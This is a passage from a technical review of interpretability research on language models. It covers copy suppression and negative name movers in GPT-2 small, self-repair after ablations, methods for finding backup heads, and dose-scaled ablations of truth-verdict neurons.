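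The same is true of L9H9. Its denoising effect is +2.575, the largest of any head, but its INT is −2.281, so its noising effect is +0.294. That is about a ninth of its denoising effect and ranks twelfth among the 144 heads, but it is still positive. The effect of the name mover L10H0 also stays positive, falling from +0.821 under denoising to +0.378 under noising. L9H6's effect changes sign, even though all three heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. We therefore can't tell from a head's functional group whether its effect will shrink or reverse.

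### A group of heads that reverses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in the 118 heads outside the circuit, taken as one group. They compared three ablations:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| the 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| the 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| all 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. If the two groups acted independently, the joint fall would be 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual fall is 3.68, so the cross-interaction is 3.68 − 6.19 = −2.51, or −2.52 before rounding. The effect of the outside heads is then

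$$\text{with the circuit intact: } +1.44 \qquad\qquad \text{with the circuit ablated: } 1.44 - 2.52 = -1.08$$

The heads outside the circuit support the right answer when the circuit is intact, but when the circuit is ablated, removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the effect.

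When every head carries its ABC activation, no information about "Mary" or "John" can reach the final position, so the model should have no preference between them on average. The fall of 3.68 must then be about equal to the whole original logit difference, which Wang and colleagues measured as 3.56. Removing only the circuit lowers the difference by 4.75, to about −1.1. The remaining 118 heads therefore do worse than no heads at all, making "John" about three times as likely as "Mary".

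One possible explanation is that some outside heads promote any name that has appeared recently or often, which on these prompts is "John". In the intact model, the circuit would outweigh them, and other outside heads would help by supplying information that the circuit needs. The three ablations cannot test this because they treat all 118 outside heads as one block.

The size of the group effect also depends on the procedure. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by only 0.46, even though they kept each circuit head intact at only some token positions. They replaced the ablated activations with averages over many ABC prompts, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from single ABC prompts.

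### Copy suppression

The best available explanation of L10H7 comes from McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*. They studied what the head does on ordinary web text and concluded that it mainly lowers the probability of words that the model is about to repeat. This takes three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
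2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love", because its query at the current position reflects that prediction.
3. L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

L10H7 helps only when the prediction it suppresses is wrong. Repeating "love" would be a mistake, so suppressing it helps. On IOI prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", which has appeared before but is also the right answer. L10H7 suppresses it in the same way, which lowers the score.

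This would also explain why the harm depends on the name movers. If they don't predict "Mary", L10H7 has no such prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers' input to the negative name movers, and nothing else, with its ABC version. L10H7 then gave "Mary" just 0.08 more attention than the first "John", and L11H10, the other negative name mover, gave it just 0.0006 more. After the name movers were ablated, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise in later heads' direct contributions.

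Part of the evidence about how L10H7 behaves on web text comes from its weights. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given token, and for 95.72% of the vocabulary it was the same token. The exceptions to the suppression were mostly function words such as "of" and "the".

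For a test on real text, they removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. The head could pass on information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. This brought the model's output distribution 76.9% of the way back from full removal of the head's direct effect to normal. That is strong evidence for a single attention head, but several other results make it less decisive:

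- The same restricted version also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so the test is fairly lenient.
- The figure falls to 45% if the score is the absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error) on each token.
- When McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's attention only from how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, they recovered just 25% of the effect. Adding similar words and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61%.

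The low 25% shows that something besides the predicted token guides the head's attention. On IOI prompts, the name movers' output has a part that raises the logit of "Mary" and a second part at right angles to the first. The second part contributed slightly more to L10H7's attention than the first, but McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents.

L10H7 reduces the model's loss on average, but it hurts on almost as many tokens of web text as it helps, so its harm isn't limited to one artificial task. Removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the idea that such heads temper the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues caution that this tempering may be a side effect rather than the reason the head formed during training.

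### Further tests of the mechanism

If the copy suppression explanation is right, anything that weakens the prediction of "Mary" should also reduce the harm from the negative name movers. The S-inhibition head L8H6 helps direct the name movers to "Mary", so ablating it tests this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating L8H6 alone halves the harm from both negative heads, from −1.25 to −0.62 for L10H7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for L11H10. Ablating the S-inhibition head reduces the harm to some degree in all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover.

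But L8H6 may also influence the negative heads without going through the name movers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks the model's weights into small components, traces which of them determine each head's attention, and finds that L11H10 reads the signal from L8H6 directly. McDougall and colleagues left that direct route in place when they changed the name movers' output, and L11H10 still lost its preference for "Mary". If both findings hold, the signal from L8H6 cannot make L11H10 prefer "Mary" without the name movers, though it might strengthen a preference that the name movers create.

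Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, ablated the two negative name movers together, using 128 pairs of names in eight sentence patterns. Removing both heads raised the logit difference by 2.27 with the name movers intact, but by only about 0.44 without them. Erramilli replaced each head's output with its average on ordinary IOI prompts. Replacing it with zeros gave a similar result, with increases of 2.34 and about 0.65 respectively.

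The pair therefore becomes much less harmful but does not start to help. L10H7 could still reverse on its own, because L11H10 may stay harmful and outweigh it. The experiments also used different replacement values, which could matter. Both experiments support the claim that most of the harm depends on the name movers, but there is less evidence that L10H7's effect becomes positive.

Erramilli also tried to predict the logit difference after ablating arbitrary mixtures of name movers, backups and negative name movers. A model that added the effects of the three groups explained 75% of the variation on new mixtures. Allowing name movers and backups to interact raised this to 77%, while allowing name movers and negative name movers to interact raised it to 89%. On this task, then, knowing when the negative heads do harm helps more in predicting the effect of an ablation than knowing about the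 backups.

### Did the heads change, or only their inputs?

Copy suppression describes L10H7 with a single rule: the head lowers the logit of a token that the model is predicting and that has already appeared. Under this rule, the name movers change the head's input, which changes where the head attends and therefore its effect on the score. The label "negative name mover" describes what the rule does on IOI prompts. On repeated sequences of random tokens, where no names are involved, L10H7 also lowers the logit of the token that would continue the repetition, more strongly than any other head in the model.

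The rule explains why L10H7 stops hurting, but it doesn't fully explain why the head begins to help. To raise the logit difference by suppressing a name, L10H7 would have to suppress "John" more than "Mary". That could happen if "John" became the stronger prediction at the head's input once the name movers in layer 9 were gone. But in the experiment by McDougall and colleagues, the head still attended slightly more to "Mary" than to the first "John". They changed only one input to the head, so the full ablation might have a different result. Recording L10H7's attention to each occurrence of both names during a full ablation would settle whether it suppresses "John" more.

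L11H2 has no comparable rule. Its denoising effect is −0.361 and its noising effect is −0.359, so its clean activation does almost the same harm whether the rest of the network is clean or corrupted. This is plausible for a head in the last layer, since only one MLP and the final rescaling follow it. So the reversal probably occurs because L11H2 produces a different output when the name movers are missing.

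McDougall and colleagues analyzed the weights and found evidence that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. Without the name movers, L11H2 may therefore shift its attention from "John" to "Mary" and copy "Mary" instead. It would still copy whichever name it attends to, and only the name would change. Wang and colleagues described its attention only in the intact model, so this explanation needs the same check as the one for L10H7.

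L11H2 reverses even though its INT is near zero and noising and denoising agree almost perfectly on it. That agreement doesn't show that the head's effect is independent of the rest of the network, because both methods insert activations that the head produces on intact prompts. Neither method measures what the head does when its input comes from a network with parts missing.

### How far the results generalize

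Even within GPT-2 small, a head's effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect. For L11H2's noising effect, the confidence interval of ±0.033 with 1,000 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 0.53, compared with an average of −0.36. The head therefore probably helps on a fair number of prompts even when the name movers are intact.

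Copy suppression appears in other models. McDougall and colleagues repeated their attention test on every head of GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three most harmful on the IOI task. They also found weaker examples in Pythia, a family of open models trained by the research group EleutherAI. They don't explain in detail how these heads work.

There is much less evidence for these reversals outside GPT-2 small. In one version of the model retrained at Stanford, McDougall and colleagues found a head that still wrote against the right name after they ablated the earlier name movers, but less strongly. Unlike L10H7, this head attended equally to "Mary" and the second "John". In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly influence the answer attend to neither name, so the circuit there may be organized differently.

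Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran noising and denoising on larger models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but compared only how the two methods ranked the heads. Two rankings can differ widely without any head changing sign, so these comparisons are evidence of interaction but not of reversals. The researchers also warn that interactions are easy to interpret in the IOI circuit because its groups of heads have distinct functions. In a model where many heads do the same work, each interaction may mix several relationships, and a change of sign would be much harder to trace to a mechanism like copy suppression.

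## Why other units compensate when one is removed

GPT-2 small can still partly perform its task without its name movers because the negative name movers then lower the correct answer's score less and some of the backups raise it more. Researchers call this self-repair, meaning that a behaviour partly survives an ablation because later units change their contributions. The term does not imply that they do so on purpose.

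Removing a unit changes the inputs to later units, so their outputs change too. If those changes happen to favour the original answer, its score falls by less than the removed unit contributed.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

The direct effect of a unit is the change in score when the experimenter removes that unit but holds every later unit at its output from the intact run. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the effect of the resulting changes in later units' outputs. The indirect effect is the change in score when the experimenter keeps the unit's normal output but gives the later units the outputs they would have had without it.

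Suppose head A writes to the final position, and a later head B and a later neuron C both respond to what it writes. Their contributions to the logit difference are:

| Source | Intact model | A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Neuron C | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| **Logit difference** | **3.5** | **2.6** |

A's direct effect is +2.0 and its total effect is 3.5 − 2.6 = +0.9. If A keeps its +2.0 while B and C take their values from the right-hand column, the score is 4.6, so the indirect effect is 3.5 − 4.6 = −1.1. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here only because the example leaves out the final rescaling. Self-repair is the direct effect minus the total effect, or 1.1 points. B contributes 0.7 of that by adding more, and C contributes 0.4 by subtracting less.

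With enough self-repair, the total effect changes sign. If B had risen to +2.7, the score without A would be 4.1 and A's total effect would be −0.6. A would then look harmful under ablation, even though it writes 2.0 points towards the right answer.

Later units can also depend on A, which makes A's total effect larger than its direct effect. Units that write only at earlier positions have no direct effect, because their information reaches the final position only through attention heads.

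### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer or MLP at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, using 15 of these prompts for each ablation. The score was the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They recorded the direct effect of every layer before and after each ablation.

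On most prompts and in most layers, a layer's direct effect was larger than the total effect of ablating it. This was unexpected because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers, which should make the total effect at least as large. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLPs responded too. Many of them lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was removed.

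In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers contributed more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, late MLPs contributed nearly all of it.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show two ways a unit can have a total effect of zero. Suppose the unit contributes an amount $u$ to the output. In what they call erasure, a later unit always subtracts whatever the first one adds, so the output is 0 with or without the first unit. In self-repair, the later unit contributes nothing while the first is present and supplies $u$ when it is missing, so the output is always $u$. Ablating the first unit doesn't change the output in either case, so to distinguish them an experimenter has to look at the later unit in the intact model, where it contributes $-u$ under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

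The Chinchilla result also shows that backups can form without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes them, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla without it.

### Rescaling and anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the token that actually came next. A head typically has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, but it was usually incomplete.

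Some of it came from the final rescaling of the stream (layer normalization). Let $r$ be the length of the stream before the ablation divided by its length afterwards. If no later head or MLP responds, then

$$\text{total effect} = r \times \text{direct effect} - (r - 1) \times \text{score}$$

A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream. This makes $r$ larger than 1 and amplifies everything that remains. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, an $r$ of 1.02 reduces the total effect to 0.51 − 0.20 = 0.31. An $r$ of 1.06 gives 0.53 − 0.60 = −0.07, so the head appears harmful.

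This reversal occurs in practice. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the model's design means no later head or MLP can respond. On some tokens, the logit of the correct token rose even though the head's direct contribution to it had been positive. Zeros shorten the stream more reliably than other replacement values. For another head in that layer, $r$ was above 1 on every token they examined when they used zeros, compared with 91% when they inserted activations from unrelated text.

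They estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this figure as rough. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging, because the raw ratios were often extreme. They note that the average could also be 30% if rescaling outweighed the direct effect on 30% of tokens and did little on the rest.

Rushing and Nanda call the other mechanism anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They traced much of this effect to a few neurons at a time. On more than 40% of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, a single one of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect.

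The study gives no overall share for anti-erasure, because small changes in the set-up could alter it a lot. The neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the last MLP also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out.

The amount of repair varied just as much. For the same head, it ranged from almost none of the direct effect on some tokens to more than all of it on others, where removing the head improved the prediction even though its direct effect was helpful. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of ablating the head there. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

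It is also unclear why training produces this compensation, since nobody removes units from a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects its remaining errors. Several heads could then do the same job, and a later one would do it only if an earlier one had not.

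They found support for the hypothesis in a GPT-2 medium head whose direct effect shrank when they added its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. But they had the impression that previous-token heads and induction heads are not repaired, so the hypothesis may apply only to some kinds of heads.

### Dividing the repair among its sources

More recent experiments measure these sources side by side. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the IOI task and zeroed the heads that copy the right name to the output. They then split the repair, the gap between the summed direct effect of these heads and their total effect, into three parts:

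- less suppression from copy-suppression heads
- changes in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, which would include any anti-erasure neurons
- the final rescaling

When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair totaled 0.97 points, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 from rescaling.

Rescaling probably matters less here because the term that produces the repair in the formula above grows with the score, and a logit difference is usually much smaller than a single logit. An $r$ of 1.02 adds 0.20 to a logit of 10 but only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) also reports little rescaling (at most 4.5% of the audited response) and argues that most compensating units already oppose the signal before any removal.

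The amount of repair varied greatly with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads that had each directly raised the logit difference, by 0.5 points in total. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the repair was about 0.55 points, so removing the heads raised the logit difference by about 0.05. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the repair was only about 0.12 points, so the logit difference fell by 0.38. These figures are interpolated between neighbouring ablation settings, so the small increase in the 410-million model is less certain than the difference between the two models.

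Copy suppression accounts for much of this difference. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 points, so reducing their suppression could compensate for a large loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they lowered it by only 0.2 points. Other attention heads also compensated less in the larger models.

The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss, so we can't conclude that self-repair is weak in all large models. That experiment removed whole layers, used factual prompts and scored a single logit, and any of these choices could explain the stronger self-repair.

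Repair also occurs when heads are damaged rather than removed. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter model to 4-bit precision. The heads' direct contribution to the logit difference fell by 1.70 points, but the logit difference itself fell by only 0.54.

### Finding backups with a second round of ablations

A backup can have little effect until another unit fails, so a search of the intact model may miss it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* introduces a method that starts with a set $S$ of units known to matter, such as the three name movers. The researchers ablate every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ already removed, and rank the heads by how much the size of their effect grows:

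$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated, } S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated, } S \text{ present})$$

To calculate the size $\mathcal{E}$, let $v_i$ be the change in token $i$'s logit when $u$ is ablated, and $p_i$ the probability that the intact model gives that token. Then

$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

averaged over prompts. Subtracting $\bar v$ discards any shift shared by all logits, since such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the sum covers the whole vocabulary, the researchers don't have to specify a right answer.

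They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit in the intact model. Let $q$ be 1 when $S$ is present and 0 when it is removed, let $b$ be the backup's activation, and let the score be

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

An irrelevant unit $n$ does not appear in this formula. Both $b$ and $n$ have an activation of 1 in the intact model. While $q = 1$, the score is 1 whatever $b$ is, so ablating either unit changes nothing, and the score's derivative with respect to each is zero. Any method that scores each unit by its activation, derivative or single-ablation effect therefore gives $b$ and $n$ the same value. When $q = 0$, the score equals $b$, so ablating $b$ removes the behaviour, while ablating $n$ still does nothing. With values of 0 and 1, this is the OR case.

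The proof covers only methods that examine each unit separately and only backups that are completely dormant. Real backups are easier to find. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how much they attend to "Mary" in the intact model separates the known backups from other heads very well, though this requires knowing what a name mover looks like.

The researchers tested the method on the eight backup name movers and 133 other heads, excluding the name movers themselves. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above one of the other heads chosen at random. Random guessing would give 0.5.

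| Ranking of heads by | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| effect size in the intact model | 0.603 |
| best intact-state method (based on gradients) | 0.665 |
| effect size with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| growth in effect size | 0.941 |
| change in the gradient-based score after removal | 0.938 |

The last two rows are nearly equal, so most of the improvement comes from comparing two states of the network, whichever score the researchers use. Even so, only four of the eight heads with the most growth are known backups.

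To check whether any similar damage would reveal the backups, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in damage to task performance, change in the output and depth in the network. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

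Growth's advantage over intact effect size does not depend on the original labels. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which could favour a method that also removes them. The researchers testing growth therefore built another reference set of five heads using only measurements from the intact model. Growth had an ROC-AUC of 0.983 for finding these heads, compared with 0.444 for intact effect size.

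The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The ranking by growth correlated positively with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### What the name movers and backups do together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* compares the small loss from zeroing the name movers with the losses for the backups and for both groups together. The intact logit difference is 2.57:

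| Heads zeroed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when zeroed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The backups have a joint effect of 0.30 when the name movers are present and 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 when the name movers are removed. The cross-interaction between the two groups is therefore 1.02 − 0.30 = +0.72, so ablating either group alone gives a poor estimate of the effect it can have.

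These figures should not be combined with those from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' 1,000 pairs of prompts, because that study inserted activations from ABC prompts instead of zeros, used different prompts, and had a different starting logit difference.

The heads' direct contributions to the logit difference show where the compensation comes from:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
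| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups gain 1.11 points, but the other 133 heads gain slightly more, 1.16 points, and go from hurting to helping as a group. These 133 include the two negative name movers, which probably account for much of the change because they have less to suppress. Saying that the backups take over from the name movers therefore leaves out about half of the combined gain.

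The researchers tested whether the backups' response matters by removing the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups' outputs could change. This extra drop was about half of the backups' gain in direct contribution, perhaps because later units also compensated for the freezing.

### Why growth does not reveal a change of sign

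$\mathcal{E}$ squares the changes in the logits, so it measures the size of a head's effect on the output regardless of whether the head helps or hurts. The growth score is positive if this effect grew and negative if it shrank.

A simplified version with one number per head shows the problem. If a head's effect on the logit difference goes from $e_1$ to $e_2$ when $S$ is removed, its growth is $e_2^2 - e_1^2$:

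| Effect with $S$ present | Effect with $S$ removed | Growth | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.24 | helps more |
| −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.32 | hurts more |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | hurt, now helps |
| −1.25 | +0.27 | −1.49 | hurt, now helps |

The last row uses the effects of L10H7, the negative name mover that reverses in the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. A head that reverses gets a positive score only if its new effect is larger than its old one, so a ranking by growth would put a head like L10H7 near the bottom, below heads that do nothing. A head that becomes more harmful can rank as highly as a backup. The real score uses the whole vocabulary, so these numbers don't predict L10H7's actual rank, but that score also loses the sign by squaring.

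The researchers also tried ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the logit difference, which keeps the sign. This ranking found the known backups with an ROC-AUC of 0.971 and repeatedly placed L10H7 among the top eight. But a rise from −1.0 to −0.5 counts the same as a rise from 0 to +0.5, so the size of the change does not show whether a head crossed zero either.

To find reversals, researchers have to compare each head's signed effect when $S$ is present with its signed effect when $S$ is removed. Conditional co-ablation already computes the logits needed for both, so they could report both effects without running the model again.

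## Measuring one unit's effect while another is varied by degrees

Measuring a unit's signed effect with and without another unit shows whether the sign changed, but not how the effect changed between the two measurements. It could have changed steadily, or stayed constant until the other unit was almost completely removed. To find out, Ahmad and colleagues changed an earlier unit's activation in steps and measured later units at every step. This is the most direct experimental test of whether a unit's effect changes sign with the state of the rest of the network.

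### The task and its core neurons

The researchers used four instruction-tuned models from different developers: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model read a statement and had to answer "True" or "False". The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. The true statements come from a public collection of about 1,200 facts, and the researchers made each false one by replacing the answer with another of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

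The score is the verdict margin, measured at the token where the model answers. It is the average logit of the right answer's spellings ("true", "True", "TRUE" and so on) minus the average for the wrong answer's spellings.

The units in this study are single neurons, or single directions in the output of an attention head or MLP. Each adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, which raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. Before intervening on anything, Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone to choose units whose most raised or most lowered tokens included words such as "true", "false", "wrong" or "lie".

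The researchers identified a "core" of one neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other models, that accounts for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. When they replaced these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement, the margin summed over both statements fell by between 52.7% (Llama, from 7.78 to 3.67) and 56.6% (Mistral). Nearly half of the margin remained, so on average the models still gave the right answer.

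### The dose scale

Let $a$ be the core's normal activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, and $m$ the midpoint between them. At dose $\lambda$, the experimenter sets the core to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a')$$

A dose of +1 leaves the core as it was. A dose of 0 puts the same value in the core on both statements, so the core no longer distinguishes them. A dose of −1 inverts its signal by giving each statement the other's activation. If the core's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the doses work out as follows:

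| Dose | Core on the true statement | Core on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 |
| −3 | −1 | 5 |
| −7 | −5 | 9 |

The experiment used doses of +1, +½, 0, −½, −1, −3, −5 and −7. Doses between −1 and +1 keep the core between two values it takes on real statements. Larger negative doses push it outside that range, and at −7 it may be far from any value a real statement produces.

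### Reading a later unit in the altered model

At each dose, the researchers run both statements with the core altered. They save a later unit's activation on the partner statement and insert it into the run on the original one. The unit's effect is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{margin with its own activation} - \text{margin with its partner's activation}$$

with the core at dose $\lambda$ in all runs. This is noising, carried out inside a model that someone has already changed. Altering the core shifts the margin directly, but that shift is in both terms and cancels.

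The effect of Gemma's L38.n7088 (neuron 7088 in layer 38) changed sign when the core was inverted. The neuron's vector raises the logit of "wrong". In the intact model, inserting its activation from the false partner raised the margin on true statements by 1.42, so its effect was −1.42. Inverting the core reduced the margin on true statements to 1.55 in a sample of 50 pairs. The same procedure then lowered the margin to 1.08, so the neuron's effect was +0.47, even though the model still answered correctly.

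A neuron that promotes "wrong" presumably lowers the margin on true statements because it is more active on them than on false ones. Inverting the core would make the neuron more active on false statements, so it would favour the right answer while still responding to the same signal.

### A straight line and its zero crossing

Between doses −1 and +1, the effect of most later units followed a line:

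$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the unit's effect at dose 0, which comes from information that reaches it by routes other than the core. The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the core's signal changes the unit's effect. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, and its contribution falls as the core's signal weakens.

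In the intact model the effect is own + γ. Setting $E$ to zero gives the dose at which the sign changes:

$$\lambda_0 = -\frac{\text{own}}{\gamma}$$

The crossing lies between −1 and +1 only if the slope is at least as large as "own", ignoring signs, which means the core must contribute at least as much to the unit's effect as everything else does.

Llama's L23.n8972, whose vector lowers the logit of "lie", has a fitted own value of −0.015 and a slope of −0.032. The line predicts:

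- at dose +1: −0.015 − 0.032 = −0.047
- at dose 0: −0.015
- at dose −1: −0.015 + 0.032 = +0.017

Its effect crosses zero at a dose of −0.015/0.032 = −0.47, about three quarters of the way from the core's normal activation to the partner's. This agrees with the measured effects, which are −0.04 on true statements and −0.06 on false ones in the intact model, and +0.02 on both at dose −1.

Ahmad and colleagues illustrate reversals with one neuron per model. They report that its effect goes from −0.10 to +0.25 in Llama, from −2.1 to +3.9 in Gemma, from −5.7 to +8.7 in Qwen and from −1.5 to +3.2 in Mistral. The second number in each pair comes from dose −7. The values at −1 are much less dramatic (all effects here are summed over the two statements in a pair):

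| Model | Neuron | Intact (+1) | Inverted (−1) | Dose −7 | Fitted crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | L23.n8972 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 | −0.47 |
| Gemma | L38.n7088 | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 | −0.30 |
| Mistral | L31.n8773 | −1.5 | +0.07 | +3.2 | −0.99 |
| Qwen | L27.n13033 | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 | −1.54 |

Only the Llama and Gemma neurons clearly reverse within the natural range. The Mistral neuron's effect shrinks until it is barely distinguishable from zero at the edge of that range. The Qwen neuron still hurts when the core is fully inverted. It helps at dose −3, but by then the model has switched to the wrong answer. Llama's reversal is reliable but tiny, since −0.10 is about 1% of the model's total margin of 7.78.

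All four neurons also have a negative own value, so they still hurt at dose 0. Removing the core's signal makes them less harmful, but they become helpful only once the core signals the opposite answer. A few other units cross zero before dose 0, but their slopes are very small, at most 0.015.

### How well the line fits

The core can reach 81 of the chosen units, and 68 of them have slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 are counterweights and 16 are relays. Among the other 13, seven have slopes near zero and six narrowly miss the threshold. The published comparison covers 21 crossings within the natural range and 32 that occur only beyond full inversion.

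Relays can also reverse in the other direction, from helping to hurting. Qwen's L27.n15192 helps by about 0.20 per statement in the intact model and hurts by about 0.10 at dose −3.

To test the law, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the effects at +½ and −½. The out-of-sample R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. The predictions were this accurate only when true and false statements had separate own values. With one shared value, the R² for Mistral was −0.41, which is worse than guessing each unit's average.

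The predicted doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted their effects reasonably well, and a curve with a quadratic term did better than the line. The curvature is real but small, changing the slopes by less than their standard errors. Past −1, the response levels off for most units. The law is therefore a good approximation within the natural range, but the fitted crossing for Qwen is an extrapolation. The researchers interpolated between the measured effects at −1 and −3 and put that crossing nearer −1.3.

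Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They moved single heads of the IOI circuit in steps from their clean to their corrupted activations, and the interaction between a head and its bypass grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The interaction was negative for the name mover L9H9 and positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6. They varied the same head whose interaction they measured, so the result doesn't confirm the law for later units, but it also suggests that the interaction changes gradually.

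### Where ordinary ablations fall on the scale

An ablation that sets the core to a value $v$ also has a dose, which follows from solving the first formula for $\lambda$:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}$$

In the invented example with activations of 3 and 1, zero ablation has a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. Setting the core to zero would therefore reverse and double its signal on the true statement, and double it without reversing it on the false one. Zero ablation is neutral only if the midpoint is zero, which Ahmad and colleagues say is rare for neurons specialized in a task.

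Mean ablation does better on average. If the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements, its mean is close to the typical midpoint and the average dose is close to 0. But the formula divides by the gap between the two activations, so the dose can be very large for a pair with a small gap. The largest dose in the data had a magnitude of 5.1.

Inserting the core's activation from a random statement rarely removes the signal. A donor statement with the same verdict gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, and one with the opposite verdict gives a dose near −1. The average over many draws may still look like a removal.

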